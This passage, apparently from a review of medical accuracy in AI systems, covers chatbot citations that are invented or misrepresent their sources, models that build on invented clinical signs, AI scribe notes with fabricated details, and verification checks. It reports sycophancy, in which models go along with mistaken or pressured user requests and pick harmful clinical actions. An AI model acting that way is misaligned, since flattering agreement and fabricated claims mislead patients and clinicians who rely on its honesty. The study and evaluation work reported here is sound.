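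OpenEvidence gave some unsafe advice even though its references were real. Eight clinicians reviewed the 50 hypospadias answers and raised nine flags for severe errors, five of them against OpenEvidence. It recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for a mild form of the condition, although the European guideline reserves such treatment for particular cases. It also understated the recovery time, and it answered a question about difficulty urinating after surgery with an academic list of causes, without warning that this could be an emergency. DeepSeek, which invented a third of its references, got no severe flags. Because several reviewers could flag the same answer, the five flags concern only three answers. They are weak evidence about OpenEvidence in general, but they show that checking references can miss dangerous advice.

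### Real references that do not support the claim

OpenEvidence gave a reoperation rate of 51.8% without explaining that the figure came from complex repeat operations. This was one of its lesser faults, but a parent whose son was about to have his first operation would have found a real source for the number and still misjudged the risk.

The standard early measurement of this problem is SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline that compares each statement in an answer with the web pages cited for it. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the preprint that introduced it, noted that a valid link to a legitimate website may still not support the claim. In the published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the pipeline to seven models, 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of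 statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and were sometimes contradicted by them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the responses were not fully supported.

Judging by the last two figures, the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in some responses, perhaps those for which the search had gone badly. If they were spread at random, a response with five statements would contain at least one unsupported statement 83% of the time.

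The models in that study are now old, but the problem has persisted. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 online communities, in fields from medicine to programming. An LLM judge compared 761,495 citing sentences with the pages they cited and found that 30.6% misrepresented the page. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. In most of these failures, the page did not contain the claim attributed to it at all, though the claim may still be true.

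Within one company's products, a larger model did little better than a smaller one. Reasoning before answering helped in one case. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented 18% of its sources, compared with 34% for its ordinary model, though it also cited half as often. These figures cover all fields, and the researchers could download only 58% of the cited addresses. Some of the other pages blocked automated visitors. Between 2% and 16% of each model's citations led to pages that no longer existed, so readers couldn't use them to check a claim, even if the pages were once the best sources available. One was a US government climate report on a site that had been shut down months earlier.

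### Quotations that cover part of a claim

A quotation lets the reader compare a claim with the source's words without opening another document. Zhang and colleagues tested how well 14 models could supply such quotations under favourable conditions. All the questions had answers in the four guidelines. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the relevant sections once, and every model received the same ones. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short exact quotation after each claim.

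The answers then went through a sequence of checks:

1. Software sets the citations aside and splits the answer into sentences, and a model keeps the sentences that make a clinical claim.
2. Software checks whether each of these sentences has a citation. A citation counts only for the nearest claim sentence before it.
3. Software searches for the quotation in the cited section. It ignores differences in capitals, spacing and similar details, and allows an ellipsis in the middle.
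4. A model reads the question, the sentence and its valid quotations, and nothing else. It judges whether the quotations support the sentence fully, partly or not at all, or contradict it.

Zhang and colleagues count each sentence as one claim, even if it makes several statements, so a sentence does not count as fully supported if the quotation leaves out even one detail.

Claude Opus 5 wrote 658 of these claim sentences and gave an exact quotation for 645 (98.0%). The quotations supported at least part of 643 sentences but fully supported only 244 (37.1% of the 658). In an answer about preventing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, the model recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but didn't cover when to start.

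The researchers then gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the guideline sections that the answering model had read and asked it to find support for the parts of each sentence that the quotation didn't cover. It checked 345 partly supported sentences from Claude Opus 5 and found a passage for 316, which brought the number of fully supported sentences to 560 of 658 (85.1%).

Of the remaining 98 failed sentences, 13 had no exact quotation, two had quotations that supported nothing in the sentence, and for 29 the search found no suitable passage. The other 54 went beyond the quoted text in ways the search was not meant to repair. Most of these made a recommendation sound stronger than it was, while others extended it to more patients or presented an association as a cause.

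The table compares Claude Opus 5 with five of the other models. All percentages are shares of the model's claim sentences.

| Model | Claim sentences | With a citation | With an exact quotation | Fully supported by it | After the search for better passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
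| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 both quote accurately, but GPT-5.4's quotations cover far more of what it writes. Among quoted sentences, 77% of GPT-5.4's were fully supported, compared with 38% of Claude Opus 5's. Sentence length accounts for a small part of the gap, because longer sentences contain more to support. Just over half of Claude Opus 5's quoted sentences had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of long and short sentences as GPT-5.4, its full-support rate would have been about 45%.

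Claude Opus 5's main fault, then, was quoting too little. A search of the guidelines found most of what its quotations left out, and it should have found nothing for invented details. All the models very rarely contradicted the text they quoted. Among 7,049 sentences with exact quotations, the judge found two that the quotations contradicted.

GPT-4.1 mini failed at an earlier stage, because it tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer and left most of the sentences before them without one. If each citation could count for up to five preceding sentences, the share of sentences with a citation would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%. A third of its quotations did not match the cited section, which is a more serious fault. Some of these may be loose paraphrases and others inventions, but the check doesn't distinguish them.

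After the search, 70% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims remained unsupported. The search covered only sentences that already had an exact quotation and partial support, and it succeeded for 92 of the 96 that qualified. The model's low score means that readers can't check most of its claims from the quotations, but it doesn't measure how many of those claims are invented or false.

When a quotation doesn't cover a detail in the answer, the reader can't tell whether the model invented the detail or quoted too little. The quotation about aspirin doesn't show whether "from the twelfth week" came from the guideline, so the reader has to open the guideline to check, which the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary.

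Some of the shortfall came from the prompt, which had asked for a short passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the fully supported share rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. The quotations became about a quarter longer. GPT-4.1 mini's share fell to 8.3% because it supplied even fewer exact quotations.

The exact percentages also vary by run and by judge. Two repeats of the original test gave Claude Opus 5 43.4% and 43.2%, so the headline figure is the worst of its three results. Two authors labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed closely with the judge (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81). A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, passed only 30% of Claude Opus 5's quoted sentences and 64% of GPT-5.4's, so the gap between the two models stayed about as wide. The 85.1% is less certain than the other figures because software confirmed that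 the passage picked by the search was in the guideline, but not that it supplied the missing support.

### Claims that match a poor source

Zhang and colleagues chose the four guidelines their models could cite, but a chatbot that searches the web may cite less reliable sources. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and "Are stem cells good for autism?" They ran 540 queries across five cities and collected 5,025 links. Nearly half led to research institutions and 3.7% to government and other public bodies, but 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments. The share leading to these businesses was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

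Suppose a clinic claims on its website that most autistic children improved after its stem cell treatment, and a chatbot repeats this with a link to the page. SourceCheckup and the four checks on quotations would pass the answer, because the page exists and the claim can be quoted from it exactly. A parent who relied on it would still be misled, because the clinic profits from the treatment and may have no trial to support its claim. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, said that many of the stem cell businesses they saw made unsupported claims about treating these conditions. But the percentages don't show how many answers were misleading, because they count links, and a chatbot can link to a clinic while warning against it.

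Of the commercial links, 17.3% led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions had mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells to appear in related searches. A chatbot that relies on search results can then present such a clinic as an authority.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues measured the quality of sources separately from how accurately models represented them. They rated each type of source for each field, so a personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. By this standard, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources, and for most models the rate nearly doubled in high-stakes fields such as medicine and finance. The ratings are crude because a specialist's careful blog fails and a weak journal study can pass.

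A low rate of one kind of failure did not mean a low rate of the other. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable ones. A buyer who tested for only one of these faults could pick a product with a high rate of the other. The choice of sources varied between companies but hardly at all between models from the same company, which suggests that it depends more on the company's search system than on the model.

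Readers sometimes can't tell from an answer's conclusion whether its citations are reliable. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations misrepresented the page.

### Whether readers check

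Faulty citations would do less harm if readers opened them. Seo, Jeong and colleagues state that people treat citations as evidence of a well-founded answer but rarely look at the cited pages. They support the first claim better, citing research in which adding citations made an answer seem more credible whether or not the citations supported it. For the second, they cite a 2003 study of how people judge websites and a 2023 audit of AI search engines, neither of which involved observing people using today's chatbots. It is plausible that few readers check the cited pages, but the size of the problem is unknown.

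The hypospadias study suggests that even specialists may not judge sources by how easily they can trace them. Kang and colleagues asked 23 clinicians and nurses to rank the five systems' answers for "source reliability", from 5 for the best to 1 for the worst. OpenEvidence got a median of 2, although all its citations were real and complete, while Gemini got a median of 5 with only 3 of its 40 citations fully verifiable. The specialists may have had good reason to prefer a named guideline to an obscure paper. They also thought Gemini's answers were better in general, which could have raised this rating.

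Checking references can also be slow. In the orthopaedic test, the median answer from ChatGPT-5 came with eight references, three of which had a wrong PubMed number. Bernstein and colleagues found that only 49% of all references were correct in every detail, and that 28 of 350 answers had a completely correct list. Some titles combined those of two similar papers. A reader who looks up such a title and finds nothing has to search again by author, journal and year to learn whether the article is invented or just has the wrong title. The study did not test whether the articles supported the advice, so even a correct reference shows only that the article exists.

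Checking for an identifier catches only some invented references. In the neurocritical care test, 54% of invented references had no DOI or PubMed number, compared with 26% of the others, so a missing identifier is a reason for suspicion. But Seifi and Seyfi also found three invented references with working identifiers, and DeepSeek-V3 supplied an identifier for every reference it invented.

Patients are less able than researchers to do this checking. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that they may lack database access, time, the right language or the medical knowledge to judge what they find, and that they face the task only after they already have a convenient answer. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on patient information, adds that invented references can mislead patients who try to verify what they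 have read.

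## False details in questions, prompt instructions and automatic checks

A false detail in the question can also make an answer wrong. A doctor may mistype the name of a test, or a patient may half remember a diagnosis, and the model may treat the mistake as real and base its answer on it. Developers try to prevent this with instructions in the prompt and automatic checks that run before the user sees the answer.

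### How a model builds on an invented detail

Suppose a doctor asks about a patient with chest pain and "a positive Marlow–Venn sign", which does not exist. The model computes each new token from the preceding text, which now includes the name. Named signs in medical writing are almost always real, and texts that mention one often explain it, so a likely opening for the answer is "A positive Marlow–Venn sign suggests". The model then has to finish the sentence, and it may name a heart condition because the question mentions chest pain. It may go on to recommend tests and treatment for that condition.

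Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, measured how often models elaborate on such inventions. They wrote 300 vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary patients), which physicians validated. Each vignette contained one invented lab test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The vignettes came in short and long versions with the same medical content. The researchers tested six models with default settings, with a cautionary instruction, and with the temperature set to 0, which produced 5,400 answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

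With default settings, the six models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average. GPT-4o, the best of them, did so in 53%. The odds of hallucination were slightly higher for short vignettes than for long ones.

Omar and colleagues report hallucination rates of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods". GPT-4o's rate with the cautionary instruction was far below 50%, so the range probably covers only the runs without that instruction. Medical Economics (2025) also attributes the top of the range, which it rounds to 83%, to cases without safeguards.

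### Cautionary instructions and temperature

*AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from the researchers' hospital group, Mount Sinai, describes the cautionary instruction as a single line reminding the model that the information provided might be inaccurate. The instruction lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said this cut errors "nearly in half", which is roughly right for GPT-4o, but the average fell by only a third.

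The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it may have a drawback that the experiment could not detect. Every vignette contained a made-up detail, so doubting the unfamiliar detail was always correct. In practice, most unfamiliar terms in medical questions are real, and a chatbot that doubted the diagnosis of a patient with a rare disease would serve that patient badly.

Changing the temperature did not help significantly. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have about 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5. At 0, the software takes the most likely token every time.

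A low temperature prevents errors caused by randomly sampling unlikely words, but not errors to which the model assigns a high probability. Explaining an invented clinical sign is such an error, because including the sign in the question makes an explanation of it likely.

### How realistic the test is

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classes the experiment as one that does not mimic real-world use because it involves "intentional misrepresentation". The review is right that doctors rarely include fictional diseases in their questions. The 66% rate is for questions that contain an invented detail and can't be applied to ordinary ones. But people do make accidental mistakes, such as mishearing a drug name or copying a diagnosis from another patient's file, and the model can't reliably distinguish these from deliberate errors.

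More recent tests suggest that newer models still have the problem, although these tests measure it differently. In the orthodontic test from mid-2026, 27% of answers to questions with an invented element had a fault that could change treatment. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a much larger follow-up by Omar's group, published in February 2026, with nine models and more than a million prompts. The researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and added one false recommendation to each. They also tested the models on health myths from Reddit and 300 physician-written scenarios, in wordings that ranged from neutral to emotional or leading.

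One altered summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. The error is harder to catch than an invented sign because milk and oesophagitis both exist and only the recommendation is wrong. Software that looked up every medical term in a dictionary would miss it. Klang concluded that a model's acceptance of a claim depends more on how the claim is written than on whether it is correct.

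### Agreeing with a mistaken request

A model may also go along with a request that conflicts with facts it has learned. For example, a model that would correctly call naproxen an NSAID if asked may still write a requested leaflet advising people on apixaban to replace ibuprofen with naproxen. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*. *When helpfulness backfires* attributes it to a conflict between two aims of training, honesty and helpfulness, with too much weight given to helpfulness. If so, supplying more medical facts may not help much, since the model already had the relevant one.

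In a study published in September 2026, Omar's group tested this kind of obedience in 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that the team used 601 cases. Of these, 100 came from a hospital database and the rest were variations on 50 templates. Each case came with an instruction, and the model chose among safe and potentially harmful actions. The team repeated the cases with different wordings and reminders, collecting more than 10 million outputs.

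The models made harmful choices more often under social pressure from the user. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, which cites the study, gives the rate as 9.6% without pressure and 16% with it. Reminders to verify or escalate an unsafe request lowered the rate from 16.6% to 10.1% across the experiment, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

That is a reduction of about two-fifths, similar in size to the effect of the one-line caution about invented details. Both results suggest that a reminder is worth including but will leave most errors in place. The cases were multiple-choice, and a model that picks the safe option from a list might still give unsafe advice when it writes its own answer.

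### A second pass that searches for evidence

A reminder in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Developers can add a separate check that takes the finished draft, looks for evidence, and then passes, corrects or blocks it. Ordinary retrieval instead supplies the documents before the model writes.

MedROAD V2 is an electronic medical record system with an assistant built on Claude. Boulanger (2026) describes its successor, V3, in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, and reports that making web-search verification mandatory for the V2 assistant's clinical content reduced hallucination from about 10% to about 3%. Answers took three to five times as long, so one that had taken ten seconds would take 30 to 50.

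The gain varied with the type of error:

| Type of error | Reduction with mandatory search |
|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 85–95% |
| Outdated information and guideline details | 60–70% |
| Drug dosing errors | 50–60% |

Dosing errors are the most dangerous of these and fell the least. A search can show whether an article exists, but the right dose may depend on the patient's weight or kidney function, which a search can't find.

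The evidence is limited. Two physicians assessed 50 of V2's cases, and if the hallucination rates come from those cases, the difference between 10% and 3% is only three or four cases. Boulanger also warns that most of V2's results do not apply to V3, because the two systems use the language model for different tasks.

Osama, Amjad and colleagues built a narrower check, for drugs that regulators have withdrawn or banned. Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe four steps:

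1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and recommends a drug.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, extracts the name of the drug and the condition it is meant to treat.
3. Software searches the web for withdrawals, bans and safety alerts, and the model labels the drug safe or unsafe.
4. If the drug is unsafe, the model tries again with that drug excluded. It can retry up to three times, and if no safe option remains, it declines to recommend one.

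The researchers tested five open models on 103 questions whose best answer was once a drug that regulators have since withdrawn, banned or given a black box warning (a prominent warning on the label). Without the check, the models usually chose that drug. The check reduced such answers by about 53%.

It also takes more calls to the model than an ordinary answer, which needs only one. Its first call sorts medical questions from general ones, and each attempt at an answer then takes three more. A question that uses all three retries therefore needs 13 calls and four searches.

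The test may overstate how well the check works. Almost every question had an unsafe drug as its intended answer, so a program that refused to answer anything would have scored perfectly. The unchecked models were also prompted to explain why "the correct option" was correct, which is a false premise when the listed answer is a banned drug. Many drugs with black box warnings are still in ordinary use, so recommending one is not always a mistake.

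The paper's examples from commercial models show why search alone may not be enough. When asked about chronic osteoarthritis, GPT-5.3 recommended rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because of its risks to the heart. The model had web search switched on, and its search results mentioned the withdrawal. A separate check that was able to block the answer could have acted on that information.

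But the check returns the label "safe" whenever the search finds no withdrawal, with the reason "No withdrawal status found". It also examines only the main drug, so every other claim in the answer goes unchecked.

### Rejecting numbers that are not in the input

When a model summarises data, a simple program can check the numbers. MedROAD V3 monitors patients in cardiac intensive care and estimates their risk of deterioration. When the risk is high, a language model writes a short explanation for the doctor. Before the doctor sees it, software extracts every number in the text and looks for a matching value in the data the model received, allowing for rounding and percentages. If fewer than 90% of the numbers match, the software replaces the text with a filled-in template. The check adds little delay because it doesn't call a language model again.

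Boulanger intends the threshold to tolerate an incidental figure but reject a fabricated lab value, yet both lower the score equally. A text with ten numbers, one of them an invented potassium level, scores exactly 0.90 and passes. With nine numbers, the same invention gives a score of 0.89 and the software discards the text. Boulanger describes the threshold as a policy choice and has not tested it against human judgement. Rejecting every text with an untraceable number would catch the invented value in both cases, but would also discard more texts over harmless figures.

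A bigger gap is that the filter compares only numbers, not words. Boulanger notes that a text can quote all its numbers correctly, draw an unsafe conclusion from them and still get a perfect score. In one real case, a fault in the V3 software labelled every change in a blood test as "rising", so a falling level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, reached the language model as a rising one. The filter could not detect this mistake.

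Boulanger tested the filters on 180 generated texts and found that they had no effect. The test doesn't show how many invented numbers the filters would catch from a model that produced more of them. It also doesn't measure the hallucination rate, which would have required clinicians to read the texts.

### "Not covered" as the default

A check can also label a claim "not covered" by default and change that label only if it finds a passage in its sources that supports or contradicts the claim. In *CLAIMGATE*, Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026) built such a system for spoken conversation. It picks out checkable claims and labels each one supported, contradicted or not covered. They designed it for traffic stops, where a driver or officer might misstate the law, and then tried it on claims about allergies, such as "if you're allergic to eggs you can't get a flu shot".

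For each claim, software retrieves the five most relevant rules or passages from a fixed collection. A small language model then fills in four fields in order:

- what the claim says, restated as a plain rule
- which of the five passages decides it, or "none"
- the deciding words of that passage
- whether the claim and the passage are the same, different or unrelated

Ordinary code, not the model, gives the final verdict. It turns the model's answer of "same" into "supported", "different" into "contradicted" and "unrelated" into "not covered". The verdict is also "not covered" if the model names no passage. The model can't invent a reference because it can choose only from the passages on the list.

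Leaving the verdict to code reduced serious errors, which Forcha and colleagues define as calling a true claim contradicted or a false one supported. When the model gave the verdict directly, it made 13 serious errors on 141 claims about traffic law, mostly by misreading words such as "can't" and "only". When code gave the verdict based on the four fields, there were five, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

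The main results compare the full system with the same model answering from memory:

| Claims | System | Accuracy | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 on traffic law | From memory | 59.6% | 20 |
| 141 on traffic law | CLAIMGATE | 80.1% | 5 |
| 148 on allergies | From memory | 56.1% | 20 |
| 148 on allergies | CLAIMGATE | 87.8% | 5 |

This caution makes the system miss some false claims. Of the 59 false claims about traffic law, it caught 39, labelled 16 "not covered" and called four supported. A larger model caught more of them and was more accurate overall (83.0%), but made 13 serious errors. A developer therefore has to decide how many missed false claims to accept in order to avoid one wrong verdict.

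Checking took a median of 1.86 seconds per claim on a consumer graphics card. An answer with eight claims would take about 15 seconds if the system checked them one after another.

Nobody has shown that the check would do as well on chatbot answers. Forcha and colleagues wrote the test claims themselves, in the style of speech, and the allergy collection held only 280 passages from US government sources and drug labels. Chatbots answer questions on all of medicine, so a collection that small would leave most of their claims "not covered". The collection doesn't support such claims, but another source might settle them. If users saw the label on nearly every sentence, they might stop noticing it.

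### Disagreement between repeated answers

The last kind of check needs no outside source. Software sends the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. If a model has no firm basis for an answer, it may give a different one each time. The simplest version is Kalai and colleagues' fix, in which a model abstains if two answers disagree.

A finer measure is *semantic entropy*. The software groups answers that mean the same thing, whatever their wording, and calculates

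H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. The more evenly the answers spread over different meanings, the higher it gets.

Grouping is the difficult part, because answers can overlap in meaning and the result may depend on the order in which the software compares them. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let an answer belong partly to several groups. They also replace H with Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable setting called the order. At order 2, it equals −ln Σ p_k², which gives less weight to rare answers. A simplified example with separate groups shows the effect:

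| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy | Rényi entropy, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten the same | 0 | 0 |
| Seven, two and one | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Five and five | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The two measures rank the uncertainty of the second and third cases differently. Li and Du report that their method gives steadier estimates than earlier ones, especially when there are few answers to compare. But they tested it on short answers to general questions, and a paragraph of medical advice would first have to be split into claims.

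The check takes a lot of computing, because generating ten answers takes ten times as much as generating one, and comparing them all means judging 45 pairs, each in both directions. It also requires a temperature above 0, because otherwise the answers will be nearly identical whether or not the model has any basis for them.

More seriously, a model can repeat the same error every time. In the study of 20 models that Nordqvist describes, all ten runs gave the same category of response in 80.4% of the groups of ten matched runs. That consistency is reassuring only where the response was safe. If the training text mostly supports a false claim, or the question contains an invented sign, all ten answers may agree and the score will indicate high confidence. Agreement is therefore a much weaker reason to trust an answer than disagreement is to distrust one.

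### The apixaban answer under each check

The earlier answer to the patient on apixaban contained one contradicted claim and two unverifiable ones. The table lists the results we would expect from each check, based on how it works.

| Check | "Naproxen is a safe substitute" | "Your stomach lining is healthy enough" | "I reviewed the latest studies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search on every claim | Probably caught, as the label is online | Nothing to find | Nothing to find |
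| Search for withdrawn drugs | Passes, as naproxen is still sold | Not examined | Not examined |
| Number tracing | Passes, as it has no number | Passes | Passes |
| "Not covered" default, with drug labels | Contradicted | Not covered | Not covered, or skipped as uncheckable |
| Repeated answers | Flagged only if the answers differ | Flagged only if the answers differ | Flagged only if the answers differ |

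Whether a web search helps with the two unverifiable claims depends on how the developer handles a search that finds nothing. If the software passes the claim, as the check for withdrawn drugs does, the patient gets no warning. If it deletes the claim or labels it "not covered", the patient can at least avoid relying on it.

### What makers of public chatbots choose

Few of these checks are likely to be running in the custom medical chatbots in OpenAI's store. Ogundoyin and colleagues recorded which optional features the makers of all 6,233 had switched on:

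| Feature | Share of medical chatbots |
|---|---|
| Web search | 71.2% |
| Image generation with DALL·E | 53.6% |
| Running code | 30.2% |
| Canvas, for editing text and code | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o's image tool | 14.1% |
| Actions, which connect to outside services | 2.7% |

Web search is the feature most relevant to unsupported claims, and more than a quarter of the makers had left it off. When it is on, the chatbot can search but may still answer from memory. The improvement in MedROAD V2 came from making search compulsory.

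None of the six features checks the claims in an answer. A maker could use an Action to send each draft to an outside checking service, but only 170 of the chatbots had Actions. Ogundoyin and colleagues found no accessible privacy policy for 97 of those 170, so patients may not be able to find out what happens to the symptoms they type in.

A maker can easily add a cautionary line to the chatbot's hidden instructions. The store's public listings don't include those instructions, so a patient can't tell whether a chatbot has such a line. Patients do see the name and description, which may encourage too much trust. The researchers give "Instant Diagnosis AI" as an example of a name that suggests medical authority. They scored names, descriptions, suggested opening questions and policy statements against OpenAI's usage rules, and 54.3% of the 1,000 most used chatbots exceeded their threshold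 for a violation, compared with 33.6% of the 250 least used. The threshold came from a clustering algorithm rather than from the rules, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than either percentage.

One maker had published 690 of the medical chatbots in the store, and the top 20 makers had published 26% of them. If those makers reuse their settings across chatbots, a single decision to leave out web search or a cautionary line could affect hundreds of chatbots.

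## Notes and summaries written from a conversation, record or trial report

A model that drafts a clinical note or summary is given a source, such as a consultation transcript, a patient's record or the results of a clinical trial, and asked to report what the source contains. The model therefore has much less need to recall rare facts from its training text, and anyone with the source can check each claim against it.

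That check is possible only while the source exists. Suppose an AI scribe's draft states that a patient's abdomen was soft, though the doctor never examined it. With the recording, a reviewer can at least establish that nobody mentioned the abdomen. If the clinic or the scribe's maker deletes the recording and the transcript, the claim can be checked only against what the doctor and patient remember. Once they forget, it can't be verified, yet it looks the same in the record as a real finding. Doctors may forget before they sign the note. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) quotes a doctor who said of a puzzling passage in a draft, "I don't know whether it actually happened or not happened."

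### From speech to signed note

A consultation passes through several steps on its way into the record, and each can add errors:

1. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript. It may mishear the name of a drug or attribute a sentence to the wrong person.
2. A language model turns the transcript into a draft note. It may invent a detail, reverse a "no", leave something out or draw a conclusion that nobody stated.
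3. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it. Any error the clinician misses becomes part of the record.
4. Other clinicians, and other models, read the record and summarise it.

Some omissions occur because clinicians don't say everything aloud. In the trial by Memon and colleagues at a hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast, doctors said they gave patients only the gist of a scan report, while the patient's GP would want the precise terms. Specialists in chronic disease also relied on older records that the scribe couldn't access.

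Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, list errors that physicians found in an AI scribe's drafts at the University of California, Davis. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Another reported an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram, and a third added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. The aspirin instruction probably came from the drafting step, but the first two errors could have come from either transcription or drafting. Checking notes against transcripts can miss transcription errors. For example, if the software transcribes "hydralazine", a blood pressure drug, as "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, a draft that names hydroxyzine will match the transcript despite naming the wrong drug.

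Recording the wrong drug was the most common specific fault in a review of AI scribes by Ontario's auditor general. The auditor examined tests in which scribes from 20 province-approved vendors processed two simulated consultations (Ars Technica, *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, 2026). Twelve of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed (Canadian Healthcare Technology, *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026), and nine fabricated information, such as referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) gives the second figure as 45%, which is a share of vendors, not of notes or sentences. A single fabrication in either consultation was presumably enough to count a vendor.

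When signing, the Davis physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of drafts unchanged. Word counts can't show whether an unedited draft was correct or the physician hadn't read it closely.

### Errors per sentence and errors per note

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied only the drafting step. They gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations and generated notes in 18 ways, mostly by changing the prompt. Two doctors compared every sentence of the 450 notes with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence without evidence in the transcript counted as a hallucination. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

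Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those (44%) were major. Doctors classed 82 of the 191 as fabrications and 56 as negations, which mostly contradicted what someone had said. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

As with long chatbot answers, a low rate per sentence can still mean an error in many notes. If each sentence has the same, independent chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that a note of 40 sentences contains at least one is

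1 − (1 − 0.0147)^40 = 0.45

The same calculation for major hallucinations, which affected 0.65% of sentences, gives 23%.

These results depend on the assumption that errors are independent. The average is 0.59 hallucinated sentences per 40-sentence note however they fall, but the share of notes affected could be very different:

| How the hallucinated sentences are distributed | Notes with at least one |
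|---|---|
| Never more than one in a note | 59% |
| Independently | 45% |
| Always five in an affected note | 12% |

The errors in this study clustered by prompt. In one configuration, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes written this way contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. The other 425 notes averaged one hallucination for every three notes. A hospital uses one configuration at a time, and the rate for that configuration may be much higher or lower than the pooled rate of 1.47%.

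The notes averaged 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations each. The omission rate, 3.45%, is only about twice the hallucination rate because the two percentages have different denominators. The omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, many of which nobody would expect to find in a note. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission (44% against 17%), but there were so many more omissions that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations, 286 to 84.

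Between two of the configurations, the researchers revised the style instructions and told the model to write "unknown" when the status of a problem had not come up. With these changes, major hallucinations fell from four to one across the 25 notes, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. The researchers are too generous in concluding that their best configurations make fewer errors than doctors do, a comparison based on an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. They refined the prompts on the same 25 consultations they used for testing, the prompts came from their own product, and a difference of three hallucinations could be chance.

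### Evaluations in hospitals

More recent studies have tested scribes and summarisers on real patients. In the Davis pilot, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of these and omissions in 18%. In 5.3%, they found an error that posed a risk of serious harm if uncorrected.

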